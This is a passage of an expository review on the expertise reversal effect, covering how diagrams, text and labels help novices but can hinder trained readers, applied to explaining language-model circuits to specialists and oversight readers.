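# The expertise reversal effect and the choice between diagrams and text for explaining model circuits

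## What expertise reversal means and what a circuit explanation contains

In research on learning, the expertise reversal effect is the finding that a format which helps beginners can lose its advantage, or do harm, once they know the subject better. For example, a beginner learns more from a diagram when explanatory text is written on it, but after enough training on that kind of material, the same person learns more from the diagram alone. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007), a review of the experiments up to that time, describes this change in trainees working with electrical wiring diagrams.

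Educational psychologists had studied how the best way to teach depends on the learner since the 1960s. By the 1970s one of them, Sigmund Tobias, had concluded that the more people already know, the less support and structure they need. Research on the expertise reversal effect began in the mid-1990s among researchers on cognitive load theory, which explains learning by starting from the limits of human memory. Sweller, Ayres and colleagues (2003), in *The expertise reversal effect*, reviewed the evidence that techniques which work very well for inexperienced learners can stop working, or backfire, with experienced ones.

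Some researchers now draw diagrams of the internal steps a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, takes to produce its output. They know how to read these diagrams, but an auditor or regulator who has to judge the model usually has no such training. If expertise reversal carries over to this setting, the two groups need different formats; otherwise, one well-made format may work for both.

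### Memory, diagrams and text

Working memory holds the small amount of information a person is attending to. Someone repeating a phone number to themselves, for example, can forget it when interrupted by a question. This limit applies mainly to new information. Long-term memory has no comparable limit, and the knowledge stored there changes how much fits into working memory. A schema is an organised piece of long-term knowledge that lets a person handle many details as one unit. The Chartered College of Teaching's article for teachers, *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* (2018), gives the example of 25 × 25 × 4, which is hard to work out mentally but much easier for anyone who already knows that 25 × 4 is 100.

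How complicated a diagram is therefore depends on who is reading it. Cognitive load researchers use the term element interactivity for the number of items a person must hold in mind together to understand something. In a chess position, a newcomer may see two dozen separate pieces where a club player sees four or five familiar formations. Kalyuga stresses that the count is always relative to the reader, because the reader's knowledge determines what the elements are.

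Three more terms apply when text accompanies a diagram. Split attention is the mental effort of connecting the two when they are apart and neither makes sense alone, as when furniture instructions put a numbered drawing on one page and the part names on another. The integrated format removes that effort by placing the text on the diagram, next to the parts it describes, as a metro map does when it prints each station's name beside its dot. Redundancy is the effort of processing information that repeats something else, as when a speaker reads out, word for word, a slide that the audience is already reading.

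Text can be redundant with what the reader already knows, not only with other material on the page, and Kalyuga treats this kind of redundancy as the core of expertise reversal. A trained reader learns nothing new from a label that explains a symbol to a beginner. So whether a piece of text fixes split attention or creates redundancy depends on whether the reader could have understood the diagram without it.

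### Crossover and narrowing

Suppose beginners and trained readers study a device. Half of each group uses a diagram with text on it, and the other half uses the diagram alone. Everyone then takes a test marked out of 100. The average scores below are invented.

| | Beginners | Trained readers |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram with text on it | 70 | 80 |
| Diagram alone | 50 | 90 |

These four scores show a crossover, the strong form of the effect, in which one format is better for beginners and the other is better for trained readers. If the 90 were an 80, the text would still raise beginners' scores by 20 points, but trained readers would score the same with or without it. This would be a narrowing, the weak form, in which a format helps beginners and makes little or no difference to trained readers.

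The trained readers outscore the beginners in both rows of either version of the table. "Reversal" refers to a change in which format suits the reader, not in which group scores higher. According to the Chartered College of Teaching article, experts usually still do better than novices in every format, even where the effect fully reverses. In many real situations, the article adds, the effect stops short of a full reversal, especially when the gap in knowledge between the two groups is not wide.

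The best choice of format depends on which pattern holds. With a narrowing, it makes sense to put the text on the diagram for everyone, since beginners gain and trained readers lose nothing that the test can detect. With a crossover, any single format lowers one group's scores. In the table, trained readers score 10 points lower when the diagram has text, and beginners score 20 points lower when it doesn't. Making two formats is worthwhile only if there is a crossover and the loss is large enough to justify the work of producing both and deciding who gets which.

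Researchers compare results from different tests by means of an effect size, written *d*. It is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. If the standard deviation in the invented example is 20 points, the advantage of adding text is

*d* = (70 − 50) / 20 = 1.0 for beginners, and

*d* = (80 − 90) / 20 = −0.5 for trained readers.

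Kalyuga presents the results of several dozen comparisons in this way, ordering the two formats in each so that the value for novices should be positive. A negative value for experts then indicates a reversal. The summary also lists the gap between the two values, which would be 1.5 in the invented example, but the same gap can result from a crossover or a narrowing. Two real entries both have a gap of 0.75. In the first, Pollock and colleagues initially taught complex material as isolated pieces. On the more demanding test questions, this method had an effect size of 0.86 for less knowledgeable learners and 0.11 for more knowledgeable ones, which is a narrowing. In the second, Leahy and Sweller had schoolchildren either study instructions for reading a bus timetable or imagine carrying them out. On the easier questions, studying had an effect size of 0.38 while the children were novices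 and −0.37 once they had experience, which has the shape of a crossover.

A negative effect size does not by itself prove a reversal. Kalyuga reports an effect size of −0.90 for knowledgeable readers in one comparison of hypertext with ordinary linear text. That is a large effect, but the figure is based on ten people and the difference was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly have produced it.

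### Who counts as an expert

Experiments on expertise reversal mostly use "expert" in a narrower sense than the everyday one of someone with years of practice. Kalyuga defines task-specific expertise as the ability to perform fluently in one class of tasks, typically shown by skipping some or all of the intermediate steps of a solution. By this definition, a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper. Leahy and Sweller's participants were primary school pupils who served as novices at the start and as relative experts two weeks later. Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller followed groups of trainees through a series of sessions and chose narrow tasks so that skill would rise noticeably within several weeks.

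The labels are also relative to the other participants in the study. Seufert tested ways of helping students connect a scientific text with its pictures, and sorted the students into three levels of prior knowledge. The lowest group knew too little to use the help, so Kalyuga counts the middle group as the novices when comparing the results with other experiments. A "novice" in this literature can therefore be someone who already knows the field's basic concepts, and a complete outsider may fall below the range the experiment covers.

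Kalyuga offers one reason to expect such results to apply at least partly to people with long careers. High-level professionals are usually also fluent at the routine tasks of their field, so they have the narrow kind of expertise too. But they also have habits, responsibilities and ways of working around a bad document that a trainee of three weeks lacks, and only studies of professionals can show whether these change the result.

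Expertise can mean subject knowledge, which is knowledge of what an explanation is about, or notation literacy, which is knowledge of what the symbols and layout of a kind of diagram mean. A concert-goer may know a symphony by heart but be unable to read the score, while a trained sight-reader can follow the score of a piece she has never heard. Both might struggle with an annotated score, but different annotations would help them.

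An experiment by Clarke and colleagues, which Kalyuga also reviews, comes close to separating the two, although it concerned a tool and not a diagram. Students learned mathematics using spreadsheets, and were taught the spreadsheet skills either before the mathematics or along with it. Those who knew little about spreadsheets learned more mathematics when the spreadsheet lessons came first, with an effect size of 1.47. Those with more spreadsheet experience learned more when both were taught together (−0.30). The groups had only eight and twelve students, so the exact effect sizes are not very reliable. Still, the better order for teaching the mathematics varied with how well students already knew the tool.

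Most experiments with diagrams do not separate knowledge of the symbols from knowledge of the subject. A course built on wiring diagrams presumably teaches people both what the symbols mean and how the equipment works. If the bare diagram works better for them afterwards, either or both kinds of learning could be responsible.

### Features, circuits and attribution graphs

In the wiring experiments, "circuit" means an electrical circuit, while in research on language models it means a part of the model's internal computation.

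A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token results from an enormous number of numerical operations, which arise in training rather than being written by developers. Interpretability research tries to describe these operations in terms that people can understand. Many of a model's individual artificial neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, uses features instead. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that a person can interpret, such as one that becomes active when the text contains the word "digital".

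A circuit is a set of features together with the influences among them that lead to some behaviour. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as what remains of the model's entire computation after discarding whatever was irrelevant to the output of interest. Its standard example is a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features that represent Texas become active first, and these promote the answer "Austin". The model uses this intermediate step to reach its answer. When researchers replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento", according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*.

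An attribution graph is a diagram of such influences for one prompt. Its nodes are mainly the tokens of the prompt, the features active on it and the candidate outputs, and its arrows show how strongly each node contributed to another. Ameisen and colleagues report that a graph often contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, even after software has removed the less important parts. They consider this too much for anyone, including themselves, to interpret all at once. The graph also describes a more readable stand-in for the model, so they test what it shows by altering features inside the original model and observing how the output changes.

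To make the graphs manageable, researchers merge features with similar roles into a supernode, which they draw as one labeled box. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a model completing an acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, all that matters is that the word begins with D, so the researchers merge the three into one box. A supernode does in a graph roughly what a schema does in memory, but someone other than the reader has chosen the grouping. On another prompt, the reader might need to see the differences between those three features.

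A circuit explanation is any account, drawn or written, of the internal steps by which a model produced a behaviour. It can be an attribution graph, a simplified drawing made of supernodes, or plain prose. Anthropic published all three forms on a single day in March 2025. The *Circuit Tracing* paper included interactive graphs, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) was a long technical study of one of the company's commercial models, and *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) described the work in prose.

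Two groups of people might read such explanations. Specialist readers are researchers who read attribution graphs as part of their job. Oversight readers are auditors, regulators, managers or policymakers who must judge a model without training in reading those graphs. These groups differ from the experts and novices in laboratory studies. A specialist may have years of experience rather than weeks, and an oversight reader may be highly accomplished in law, finance or medicine and know far more than the specialist about the topic of the prompt.

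The subject of a circuit explanation is the model's computation, so subject knowledge here means knowing how the model works, not knowing the topic it was asked about. A physician who examines how a model came to give dangerous medical advice can tell that the advice is dangerous but may have no idea what a feature is. A software engineer on the same audit team may understand language models well but never have seen an attribution graph, and so needs a key to the symbols. The physician needs both the key and an explanation of what goes on inside the model.

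## Why extra explanation could hinder a reader who knows the subject

Text that explains a diagram helps a beginner who can't follow the diagram alone. It is less obvious why the same text would lower the score of someone who already understands the diagram. Proposed explanations involve the limits of memory, how hard people think while reading, whether they know the notation, and what they are trying to find out. These explanations agree about many cases, but they lead to different choices about what to give a beginner.

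### Text that duplicates the reader's knowledge

In Kalyuga's account, an expert's schemas direct her attention to the parts of a task that matter and guide her next step. A novice lacks these schemas and, without help, has to try one thing after another, which uses up working memory and leaves little for learning. Explanatory text stands in for the missing schemas by showing the novice where to look and what follows from what.

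An expert who reads the same text already has schemas that provide the same guidance. She has to check the text against them, which takes working memory she could have used to learn something new. If the text explains the subject differently from the way she thinks about it, resolving the conflict takes further effort. For people with partial knowledge, Kalyuga considers it ideal for the text to cover only the unfamiliar parts.

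In ordinary redundancy, by contrast, two sources outside the reader repeat each other. Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller (1999), in *Managing Split-attention and Redundancy in Multimedia Instruction*, found this kind of redundancy among beginners. They taught 34 apprentices with little or no soldering experience to use a diagram of the temperatures at which different solders melt. Apprentices who only heard the explanation did better on the tests than those who also saw the same words on the screen. The written words repeated the spoken ones regardless of what the apprentices knew.

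An editor can find that kind of repetition by examining the material alone, but has to know who the reader is to find text that repeats what the reader already knows. Cutting that text may harm a reader who doesn't know it.

Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller (2017), in *The Expertise Reversal Effect is a Variant of the More General Element Interactivity Effect*, restate the account in terms of element interactivity, the number of elements a person must handle together. An element can be a symbol, a concept or a procedure. Learning the chemical symbols is hard because there are many of them, but element interactivity is low because a student can learn that Cu stands for copper without thinking about hydrogen. The equation *x* − 3 = 2 has far fewer symbols, but they make sense only in relation to one another. Someone who knows algebra can treat the whole equation and its solution as one element.

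Knowing the subject therefore has the same effect as simplifying the material. Techniques for reducing memory load help only when the load is high, so their benefit disappears as the reader learns. An expert who has to study the explanation must also compare it with the solution she already knows, which gives her more elements to hold in memory.

### Counting the elements in a starter circuit

Kalyuga and colleagues also used a small circuit called a starter, in which one button turns a light on and another turns it off. Electricians use the same arrangement to start and stop motors. The circuit has a circuit breaker, a stop button, a start button, a coil, a switch and a light. When someone presses the start button, the light comes on, and it stays on after they let go. To understand why, a reader has to put six facts together:

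1. The circuit breaker lets current into the circuit.
2. The stop button lets current through unless someone presses it.
3. The start button lets current through only while someone presses it.
4. Current in the coil makes it pull the switch closed.
5. The closed switch gives the current another route, around the start button.
6. The light is on whenever the coil has current.

An electrician recognises the whole pattern as a start-stop circuit that holds itself on. If the light goes out as soon as she releases the start button, she suspects the switch because she knows its purpose. The table gives a rough count for each reader to illustrate the theory, and the numbers do not come from an experiment.

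| | Novice | Electrician |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram alone | 6 symbols, but none of the facts | 1 familiar pattern |
| Diagram with text below it | 12: 6 facts, and 6 matches between the text and the diagram | 1 if she ignores the text, up to 7 if she checks it |
| Diagram with text on it | 6 facts | Up to 7: her own pattern and 6 statements to check |

Placing the text on the diagram halves the novice's count because the novice no longer has to match the two, but the same text can raise the electrician's count from one to seven.

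Such counts depend on who makes them. Another person might treat the two buttons as one element, or count the meaning of each symbol separately. The electrician would probably check the statements one at a time, and so never hold all seven in mind at once. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that drawing inferences and blocking out irrelevant information probably use working memory but are hard to express as a number of elements.

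The example also shows a problem with both memory-based accounts. An electrician who sees the circuit as one element has plenty of working memory left, so six short labels might not measurably lower her score. Her low element count explains why the text stops helping (a narrowing), but not why it would lower her score (a crossover). To lower her score, the extra text would have to take up memory that she needs for something else.

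Kalyuga (2011), in *Cognitive Load Factors Moderating the Redundancy Effect in Multimedia Learning*, argues that redundant information does harm only when the material is complex, since with simple material the extra load may still fit within working memory. By this reasoning, a crossover is more likely when the circuit is large, or when the expert is learning something new from the diagram, than when she is looking at a starter she has seen many times.

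Chen and colleagues support their account with two earlier experiments in geometry. Novices learned complex problems better by studying solutions, but they learned simple formulas better by producing the answers themselves. More knowledgeable students learned both better by producing the answers, as though the complex problems had become simple for them. But producing an answer also takes more thought than reading one, which may explain the benefit.

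### Gaps that make people think

Research on how people understand texts gives nearly the opposite reason for the same effect. In this account, a less explicit format suits knowledgeable readers because it makes them work out more for themselves.

*Assessing Text Representations With Recognition* (Long, Wilson and colleagues, 2006) describes two kinds of mental representation that readers form. The textbase holds the ideas stated in the text and the links between them. The situation model combines these ideas with what the reader already knows. Readers need the situation model to solve problems or draw conclusions that the text doesn't state.

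The researchers' own materials show how leaving something unstated can help a reader who knows the subject. They wrote more and less explicit summaries of *Star Trek* episodes. The less explicit versions called one character Geordi, LaForge and the chief engineer without stating that these were the same man. A newcomer has to work this out from the story, but a fan can supply the link from memory, which connects the sentence with other things she knows about him. A more explicit version helps the newcomer but gives the fan less reason to draw on her knowledge.

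The same could be true of a diagram. An electrician who sees an unlabeled switch drawn beside the start button has to work out what it does, whereas a label would tell her before she tried. Omitting the label would not help her if she couldn't work out the answer, so the account applies only to gaps that the reader can fill. It also concerns how explicit an explanation is rather than whether it is drawn or written, so a terse paragraph could have the same effect as a bare diagram.

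A reader may not notice that an easy text has left her with a shallow understanding. Knowledgeable readers may have found the explicit text so easy that they felt they understood it without working out the details, according to a passage that Andy Matuschak, a designer of learning tools, quotes in his public notes.

The evidence for this account is uneven. Long and colleagues found that earlier experiments had produced three patterns on questions that depend on the situation model: no effect of explicitness, a benefit from gaps for knowledgeable readers only, and a full crossover. In *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect*, McCarthy, Steinberg and colleagues reported no overall effect in preliminary analyses, although gains for some readers and losses for others could cancel out in the average. In *Can We Extend the Reverse Cohesion Effect to Programming Contexts?*, Harsch, Bye and colleagues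 (2025) tested for the interaction itself in 164 students reading program code and found no robust sign of it.

### Boredom and effort

A document that explains the obvious may bore experts or seem meant for someone else, so they read the rest less carefully. Novices given a bare diagram may also stop trying, but because they don't expect to succeed. Editing Research's *how less clarity could improve active processing* (2022), an article for editors, quotes researchers on text comprehension who concluded that spelling everything out both irritates readers and stops them from thinking about what they read. These are separate problems, and either could lower a reader's score.

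Rey and Buchwald (2011), in *The Expertise Reversal Effect: Cognitive Load and Motivational Explanations*, tested whether cognitive load or motivation better explains why extra explanation can hinder experts. They recruited 104 students with no experience of the subject, a mathematical method for finding the best solution to a problem, and gave some of them practice to make them relative experts. The students then studied an animation with or without additional text. Novices scored higher with the text, and experts scored higher without it. Differences in cognitive load explained this better than differences in overall motivation.

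However, the two explanations were not fully separate, because one part of motivation, how likely students thought they were to succeed, partly overlapped with a measure of load. This makes sense, since a person who finds something hard to follow will also expect to do badly. The result is also weaker evidence about working life, because the students spent only about half an hour on the material, and a professional who receives a long report every month has more time to get bored. Kalyuga suggests that a poorly matched explanation may both overload and discourage people, which would strengthen the effect.

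### Learning to read the diagram

Another possibility is that readers differ mainly in how well they read the notation. In a wiring diagram, a line between two symbols means an electrical connection, but the distance between them usually means nothing. Someone who has never learned these conventions can't tell which features to use. Prose has conventions too, but literate adults already know most of them. A beginner may therefore do best with prose alone and find the diagram useful only after training.

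The evidence that reading diagrams is a separate skill comes largely from programming, where some languages use diagrams instead of written code. Chattratichart and Kuljis (2001), in *Some Evidence for Graphical Readership, Paradigm Preference, and the Match-Mismatch Conjecture*, describe reading graphical programs as a skill that researchers had hardly explored. Petre (1995), in *Why looking isn't always seeing*, concluded that the differences between textual and visual programs depend less on the format than on how well a representation supports the conventions experts expect.

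Petre's conclusion suggests another way extra text could hinder an expert. If labels push the parts of a circuit out of their usual positions, she may no longer recognise the pattern at a glance. The difficulty would come from the altered layout rather than from reading what she already knows, so an electrician might do as well with a labelled diagram as with a bare one if the labels left the parts where she expected them.

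Kalyuga and colleagues write that a beginner needs both the starter diagram and its text because a beginner can't understand either one alone. But that text was written to accompany a diagram. Stand-alone prose could also describe how the parts connect, and the starter example doesn't show that a beginner would fail to understand such a description.

### What the reader has to find out

Iris Vessey proposed the theory of cognitive fit in 1991 to explain why experiments on graphs and tables had produced conflicting results. In this theory, the task matters more than the reader. A graph suits questions about relationships, such as whether sales are rising, while a table suits questions about exact values. When the format matches the task, the reader can use the information directly instead of first translating it into a more suitable form. A related idea in programming research is the match-mismatch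 conjecture, which Chattratichart and Kuljis examined with first-year students.

The theory implies that a diagram of the starter is better for tracing where current can flow, and that text is better for looking up which breaker to buy. This would be true for both the novice and the electrician, though the electrician would be faster at both tasks.

A second experiment by Kalyuga and colleagues shows that the choice of test can determine whether a benefit is detected. Sixteen trainees studied the starter with text below the diagram. For half of them, clicking a paragraph gave each part and its name in the text the same colour. This group did better on questions about how the circuit worked, after the researchers allowed for differences in study time. The groups did not differ significantly at finding faulty parts in a diagram. The researchers suggest this may be because remembering where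 a few parts belonged was enough. Eight people per group is too few to establish that the format makes no difference to fault-finding.

### Whether readers can skip what they know

Experienced adults rarely read every word of a manual. If an electrician can skip the parts she already knows, she only has to glance at the extra text, and writing a separate version for experts would be wasted effort.

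Kalyuga replies that redundant text hinders people especially when they can't avoid processing it. A label printed on a diagram is right where the electrician is looking, and she may have to read it to find out that she already knows the information. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment with Shakespeare's plays that varied only where the explanations appeared. People who knew little about the plays did better with modern English explanations between the lines, while experts did better with the explanations in footnotes, which are easier to ignore.

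Narration is harder to skip than written text. Arima, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Verbal Redundancy Effect by Adding Narration to Written Text*, had 77 American students read short passages with and without a recording of the same words. On easy passages, the recording improved comprehension for students with smaller vocabularies and lowered it for those with larger ones. It made no significant difference to their memory for the exact wording. But the recording also set the reading pace, while without it students moved on when they were ready. Students with larger vocabularies may have done worse because of the fixed pace rather than the redundant words.

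Letting readers set their own pace can remove the harm from extra explanation. Kalyuga's 2011 review describes two experiments in which apprentices received spoken and written versions of the same explanation, either together or one after the other. Receiving them together was worse when the computer set the pace, but it made no difference when the apprentices did.

The objection is therefore strong for a document that someone reads on her own, with the explanations in notes or hidden until she clicks. It is weaker for a presentation, or for a diagram with so many labels that she can't see the structure without reading them.

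### What each account predicts

The next table applies the accounts to a moderately complex wiring diagram. The novice knows neither the subject nor the symbols, and the expert knows both. "Integrated" means a diagram with the text placed on it. Most entries are inferences, because few of the researchers compared all three formats.

| Account | Novice: diagram only | Novice: text only | Novice: integrated | Expert: diagram only | Expert: text only | Expert: integrated |
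|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text replaces missing schemas | Poor | Poor | Best | Best | Worse | Worse |
| Element interactivity | Poor | Poor | Best | Best | Worse if complex | Worse if complex |
| Active processing | Poor | Good if explicit | Good | Best for inference | Good if it leaves gaps | Worse for inference |
| Motivation | Discouraging | Fair | Encouraging | Engaging | Dull if obvious | Dull if obvious |
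| Notation literacy | Poor | Best | Fair | Best if conventional | Fair | Good if the layout is unchanged |
| Cognitive fit | Best for tracing | Best for looking up facts | Best if the task needs both | Best for tracing | Best for looking up facts | Best if the task needs both |

Most of the accounts predict that experts do better with the diagram alone, so that result does little to show which account is right. The first two rows are almost identical because the element-interactivity account mainly adds a way of counting interacting elements to Kalyuga's explanation.

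Ratings of effort can help distinguish the memory-load explanation from the active-processing one. If redundant text overloads experts, they should find the bare diagram easier, but if gaps in the diagram make them think harder, they should find it more demanding and still learn more from it. Kalyuga reports that in similar comparisons experts rated the shorter formats as less demanding, which supports the memory-load explanation. Active processing also predicts that gaps will help with inference but not with recalling what the text stated, whereas an overloaded reader might do worse at both.

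Researchers could test the motivational account by paying experts for correct answers. Payment should reduce the harm from extra explanation if boredom causes it, but not if the cause is overloaded working memory, which payment can't enlarge. To test cognitive fit, they could change only the task and keep the same readers and formats. If the best format changed with the task for both novices and experts, knowledge of the subject would matter less than the other accounts imply.

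For a beginner, the schema account supports putting text on the diagram, but the notation-literacy account may support leaving the diagram out. An experiment that compared only a bare diagram with a labelled one could not show which account is right, because beginners should do better with the labels on either account. The experiment would also need a group that read prose written to stand alone, without a diagram.

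The accounts conflict even more sharply over someone who knows the subject but is new to the notation, such as an electrician trained on a different set of symbols. Her subject knowledge suggests that she doesn't need the text and should get the bare diagram, but her unfamiliarity with the notation suggests that she should get prose, or at least a key.

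## Laboratory experiments with diagrams, pictures and text

The best test of expertise reversal is to teach the same people until they are skilled and see whether the format that suits them changes. This takes weeks, so most researchers compare people who already differ in what they know. But a university student and a schoolchild also differ in age, reading skill and patience, any of which could explain why they learn better from different formats.

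### Following trainees as they learn

Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller published several training studies between 1998 and 2001. At each stage, trainees studied instructions in one of the formats, rated how difficult the instructions were, and took a test. Between stages, all trainees went through the same intensive training, regardless of format. Kalyuga explains that the tasks also had to allow for harder versions, so the material became more complex as the trainees improved.

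In the 1998 study, some trainees learned from electrical wiring diagrams with explanatory text embedded in them, and others learned from the diagrams alone. At the start, the trainees with the text scored much higher. Kalyuga's review reports effect sizes of 1.67 on a test of operation and troubleshooting and 1.89 on a test of finding faults. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 1.67 means an average trainee with the text did better than about 95 percent of the trainees without it.

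Training gradually removed this advantage and then reversed it. By the end, an average trainee with the bare diagram did better than about 67 percent of those with the text on the operation and troubleshooting test (effect size −0.44) and about 81 percent on the fault-finding test (−0.88). The trainees also rated the bare diagram as easier to learn from.

These figures come from small groups. Kalyuga lists 17 people for the comparison at the start and 30 for the one after training, so the two comparisons cannot involve exactly the same people, even though the study followed trainees over time. With 30 people in two equal groups, a simple comparison needs an effect size of about 0.75 to reach statistical significance. Only the fault-finding result after training is that large. The evidence that text harmed trained readers of wiring diagrams therefore comes mainly from one of the two tests,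 while the evidence that it helped beginners is strong on both.

Kalyuga et al. (2000), in *Incorporating learner experience into the design of multimedia instruction*, ran a similar study with spoken explanations. Trade apprentices learned to use a nomogram, a chart of scales and lines from which a person reads an answer instead of calculating it. This one gave the speed, in revolutions per minute, at which to run a drilling machine or a lathe.

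*When using sound with a text or picture is not beneficial* (Kalyuga, 2000) describes the materials in more detail. In the narrated format, apprentices clicked on each step's heading and heard the instructions through headphones. The first step was to look up the range of cutting speeds for bronze in a table, and the second was to find the diagonal line for the lowest available speed in that range. While the voice explained each step, the program highlighted or animated the relevant part of the chart. The diagram-only group saw the chart without headings, words, highlights or animation.

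The first experiment also tested a chart with written text and a chart with the same words both written and spoken. Beginners did better with narration alone than with written text, but no better with both. They found the chart alone the hardest to understand. After two training sessions, the narrated-chart and chart-only groups no longer differed significantly. After a further session, the chart-only group did better on a multiple-choice test and rated their material as easier. In Kalyuga's review, the advantage of narration falls from 1.18 among 30 beginners to −0.62 among 38 trained apprentices. The second figure is slightly smaller in size than the about 0.66 needed for significance in a simple comparison of 38 people, although Kalyuga used conservative estimates when a paper gave too little data.

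By the final stage, the apprentices had more training, but the presentation had also changed. They had started each explanation with a click at the first stage, whereas at the last the narration began at once and ran without a break. Both groups had the chart on screen for the 45 seconds that the narration took. Apprentices with the chart alone could spend that time however they liked, while those with headphones had to follow the voice. Kalyuga recognises that this matters, and advises designers to let experienced people switch the narration off. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about written explanations, which people can skip.

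The apprentices trained by practising with this type of chart, and the narration explained how to use it, so they were learning to read a notation more than learning about metals or machines. On the notation-literacy account, beginners needed the narration to follow the chart, and once they could read it they did better without the narration. This explanation fits the crossover at least as well as the accounts based on subject knowledge.

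Not all of the training studies in the series ended in a reversal. Kalyuga's review lists three comparisons from 2001 between worked examples, which show a full solution, and formats that left more of the work to the trainees. Among trainees learning to write programs for relay circuits, the examples had an effect size of 0.90 at the start and 0.23 after training, so they had become less useful but not harmful. In the other two comparisons, trainees learned to write equations for such circuits, and after training they did better without the examples. The effect size fell from −0.26, which the review treats as no difference, to −0.75 when the alternative was solving problems, and from 0.69 to −0.33 when the alternative was exploring by designing their own circuits.

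### Adding pictures to words

In the wiring and nomogram studies, everyone had a diagram and the researchers added words. The psychologist Richard Mayer and his associates instead added illustrations to a text, in experiments published between 1990 and 2000 that compared students who read the text with and without them. *Multimedia Instruction* (2020), an overview of the field, gives the usual reason for adding illustrations, which is that people can learn more deeply from words and pictures than from words alone. Mayer's group found that this was usually true of students who knew little about the subject, but not of those who knew more. He suggested that knowledgeable students can use what they know to make up for a missing picture.

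For this series, Kalyuga lists only the gap between the two groups, with medians of 0.60 on questions about what the text had stated and 0.80 on questions that required students to apply it. Kalyuga describes an advantage that disappeared, so this is a narrowing rather than a crossover. Ollerenshaw and colleagues found the same pattern in 1997 after adding a computer simulation, with labels for the parts and stages of operation, to a text. Its effect size was 0.62 for 23 less knowledgeable students and zero for 18 more knowledgeable ones.

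In both lines of research, beginners did best with words and pictures together, while people who knew more could do without whichever one the researchers had added. Knowledgeable people therefore needed fewer sources, but this is little evidence of whether the one they keep should be a diagram or text. The wiring study added text, which makes it look as though experts prefer diagrams, but the same reasoning applied to Mayer's experiments, which added pictures, would imply that experts don't need diagrams.

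*Optimizing cognitive load for learning from computer-based science simulations* (Lee and colleagues, 2006) found a much sharper reversal when comparing two ways of labelling a display. In the study, 257 middle-school students used a simulation of the gas law, which relates the temperature, pressure and volume of a gas. Some students saw only the names and numerical values of these quantities, while others also saw small pictures, such as a burner for temperature and weights for pressure. The simulation had a simpler version, which spread the information over two screens, and a complex version, which showed everything on one.

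According to Kalyuga's review, the pictures in the simpler version had an effect size of 1.60 for students who knew less science and −1.39 for those who knew more. This is the widest gap of any study in the review. The two groups had 64 and 63 students, together about half of the total, which is consistent with the figures covering only the simpler version. In the complex version, where students had to consider all three quantities at once, the pictures helped both groups.

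This result seems to conflict with the argument that redundant information does harm only when the material is complex, since the harm appeared in the simpler version and vanished in the complex one. The two can be reconciled if being "knowledgeable" depends on the task. A student who can easily relate pressure to volume may struggle when temperature changes too, and then the burner becomes useful again. If so, the students who knew more science were effectively novices on the complex version. The same person could then need different formats for a small diagram and a large one, and a general knowledge test would not reveal this.

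In *Expertise reversal for iconic representations in science visualizations*, Plass and Homer (2009) tested the pictures again, using narrated visualisations with 186 middle and high school students. On the first day, which covered the motion of gas particles, students with more prior knowledge learned more. On the second day, which covered the gas laws, the researchers found a three-way interaction involving prior knowledge. Whether the pictures helped therefore did not depend on prior knowledge alone, and the crossover from the earlier study did not reappear in the same form.

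More knowledgeable students don't always do better with the plainer format. In one of Kalyuga's experiments, students learned from worked examples with either static or animated diagrams. The static diagrams were better for the 17 less knowledgeable students (0.82), and the animated diagrams were better for the 16 more knowledgeable students (−0.46). An animation shows more than a still picture, but beginners may not be able to keep up with it. With only 16 students, the second figure could easily be due to chance.

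### Explanations within a text

Experiments with prose alone can test whether the effect occurs without diagrams. McNamara et al. (1996), in *Are Good Texts Always Better*, had junior high school students read versions of a science text that differed in coherence, or how clearly the text connects its ideas. These connections can be local, between neighbouring sentences, or global, between each part and the overall topic. Removing words like "therefore" can lower local coherence, and Editing Research suggests doing this to make students draw the connection themselves.

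In the first experiment, students learned more from a biology text that was globally coherent and explained more. The second experiment used four versions of a text, which combined high or low local coherence with high or low global coherence. The researchers measured what the students already knew about the subject. Students who knew little did better with a coherent text, while those who knew more did better with the least coherent version.

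But the crossover appeared only when students had to draw inferences, solve problems or sort key words by how they were related. Kalyuga reports that both groups did better with the coherent version on questions about what the text had stated. Kalyuga gives no effect sizes for this study because the original paper lacks the necessary data, so we can't compare the size of this crossover with the one for wiring diagrams.

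Salmerón and colleagues found something similar in 2005 with hypertext, in which people choose the order of the pages. The words on each page stayed the same, and only the reading order differed. According to the summary in *Effects of prior knowledge and concept-map structure* (Amadieu, Van Gog and colleagues, 2009), people who knew little understood more when each page followed naturally from the one before, while people who knew more benefited from a less coherent order.

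Yeung and colleagues (1998) also kept the content constant, but varied where the definitions of difficult words appeared. One version put each definition directly above the word in the text, and the other put all the definitions in a glossary at the end. Fifth-grade pupils understood the text better with the definitions above the words, and university students understood it better with the glossary. The effect sizes in Kalyuga's review are 0.30 for the 48 pupils and −0.53 for the 28 students.

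University students differ from ten-year-olds in much more than vocabulary, so the researchers repeated the comparison within the eighth grade, with 56 pupils from remedial English classes and 57 more knowledgeable pupils. Having the definitions in place again had an effect of −0.53 for the more knowledgeable pupils, but the remedial pupils gained almost nothing (0.13). Yeung's 1999 replication with secondary school and university students found much larger effects of 1.08 and −0.79, although the second figure is based on 17 people.

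In the eighth-grade experiment, the format meant for weaker readers did little for them and lowered the scores of stronger readers, so it affected the stronger readers more. Stronger readers did better when the same explanations were placed where they could ignore them, as with the footnotes to Shakespeare's plays.

### Maps made of boxes and lines

Attribution graphs consist of nodes joined by arrows, so the most relevant experiments are those on node-and-link displays. One such display is the knowledge map, in which boxes contain the ideas of a topic and lines show how the ideas are related. A line might mean that one thing causes another or is part of it.

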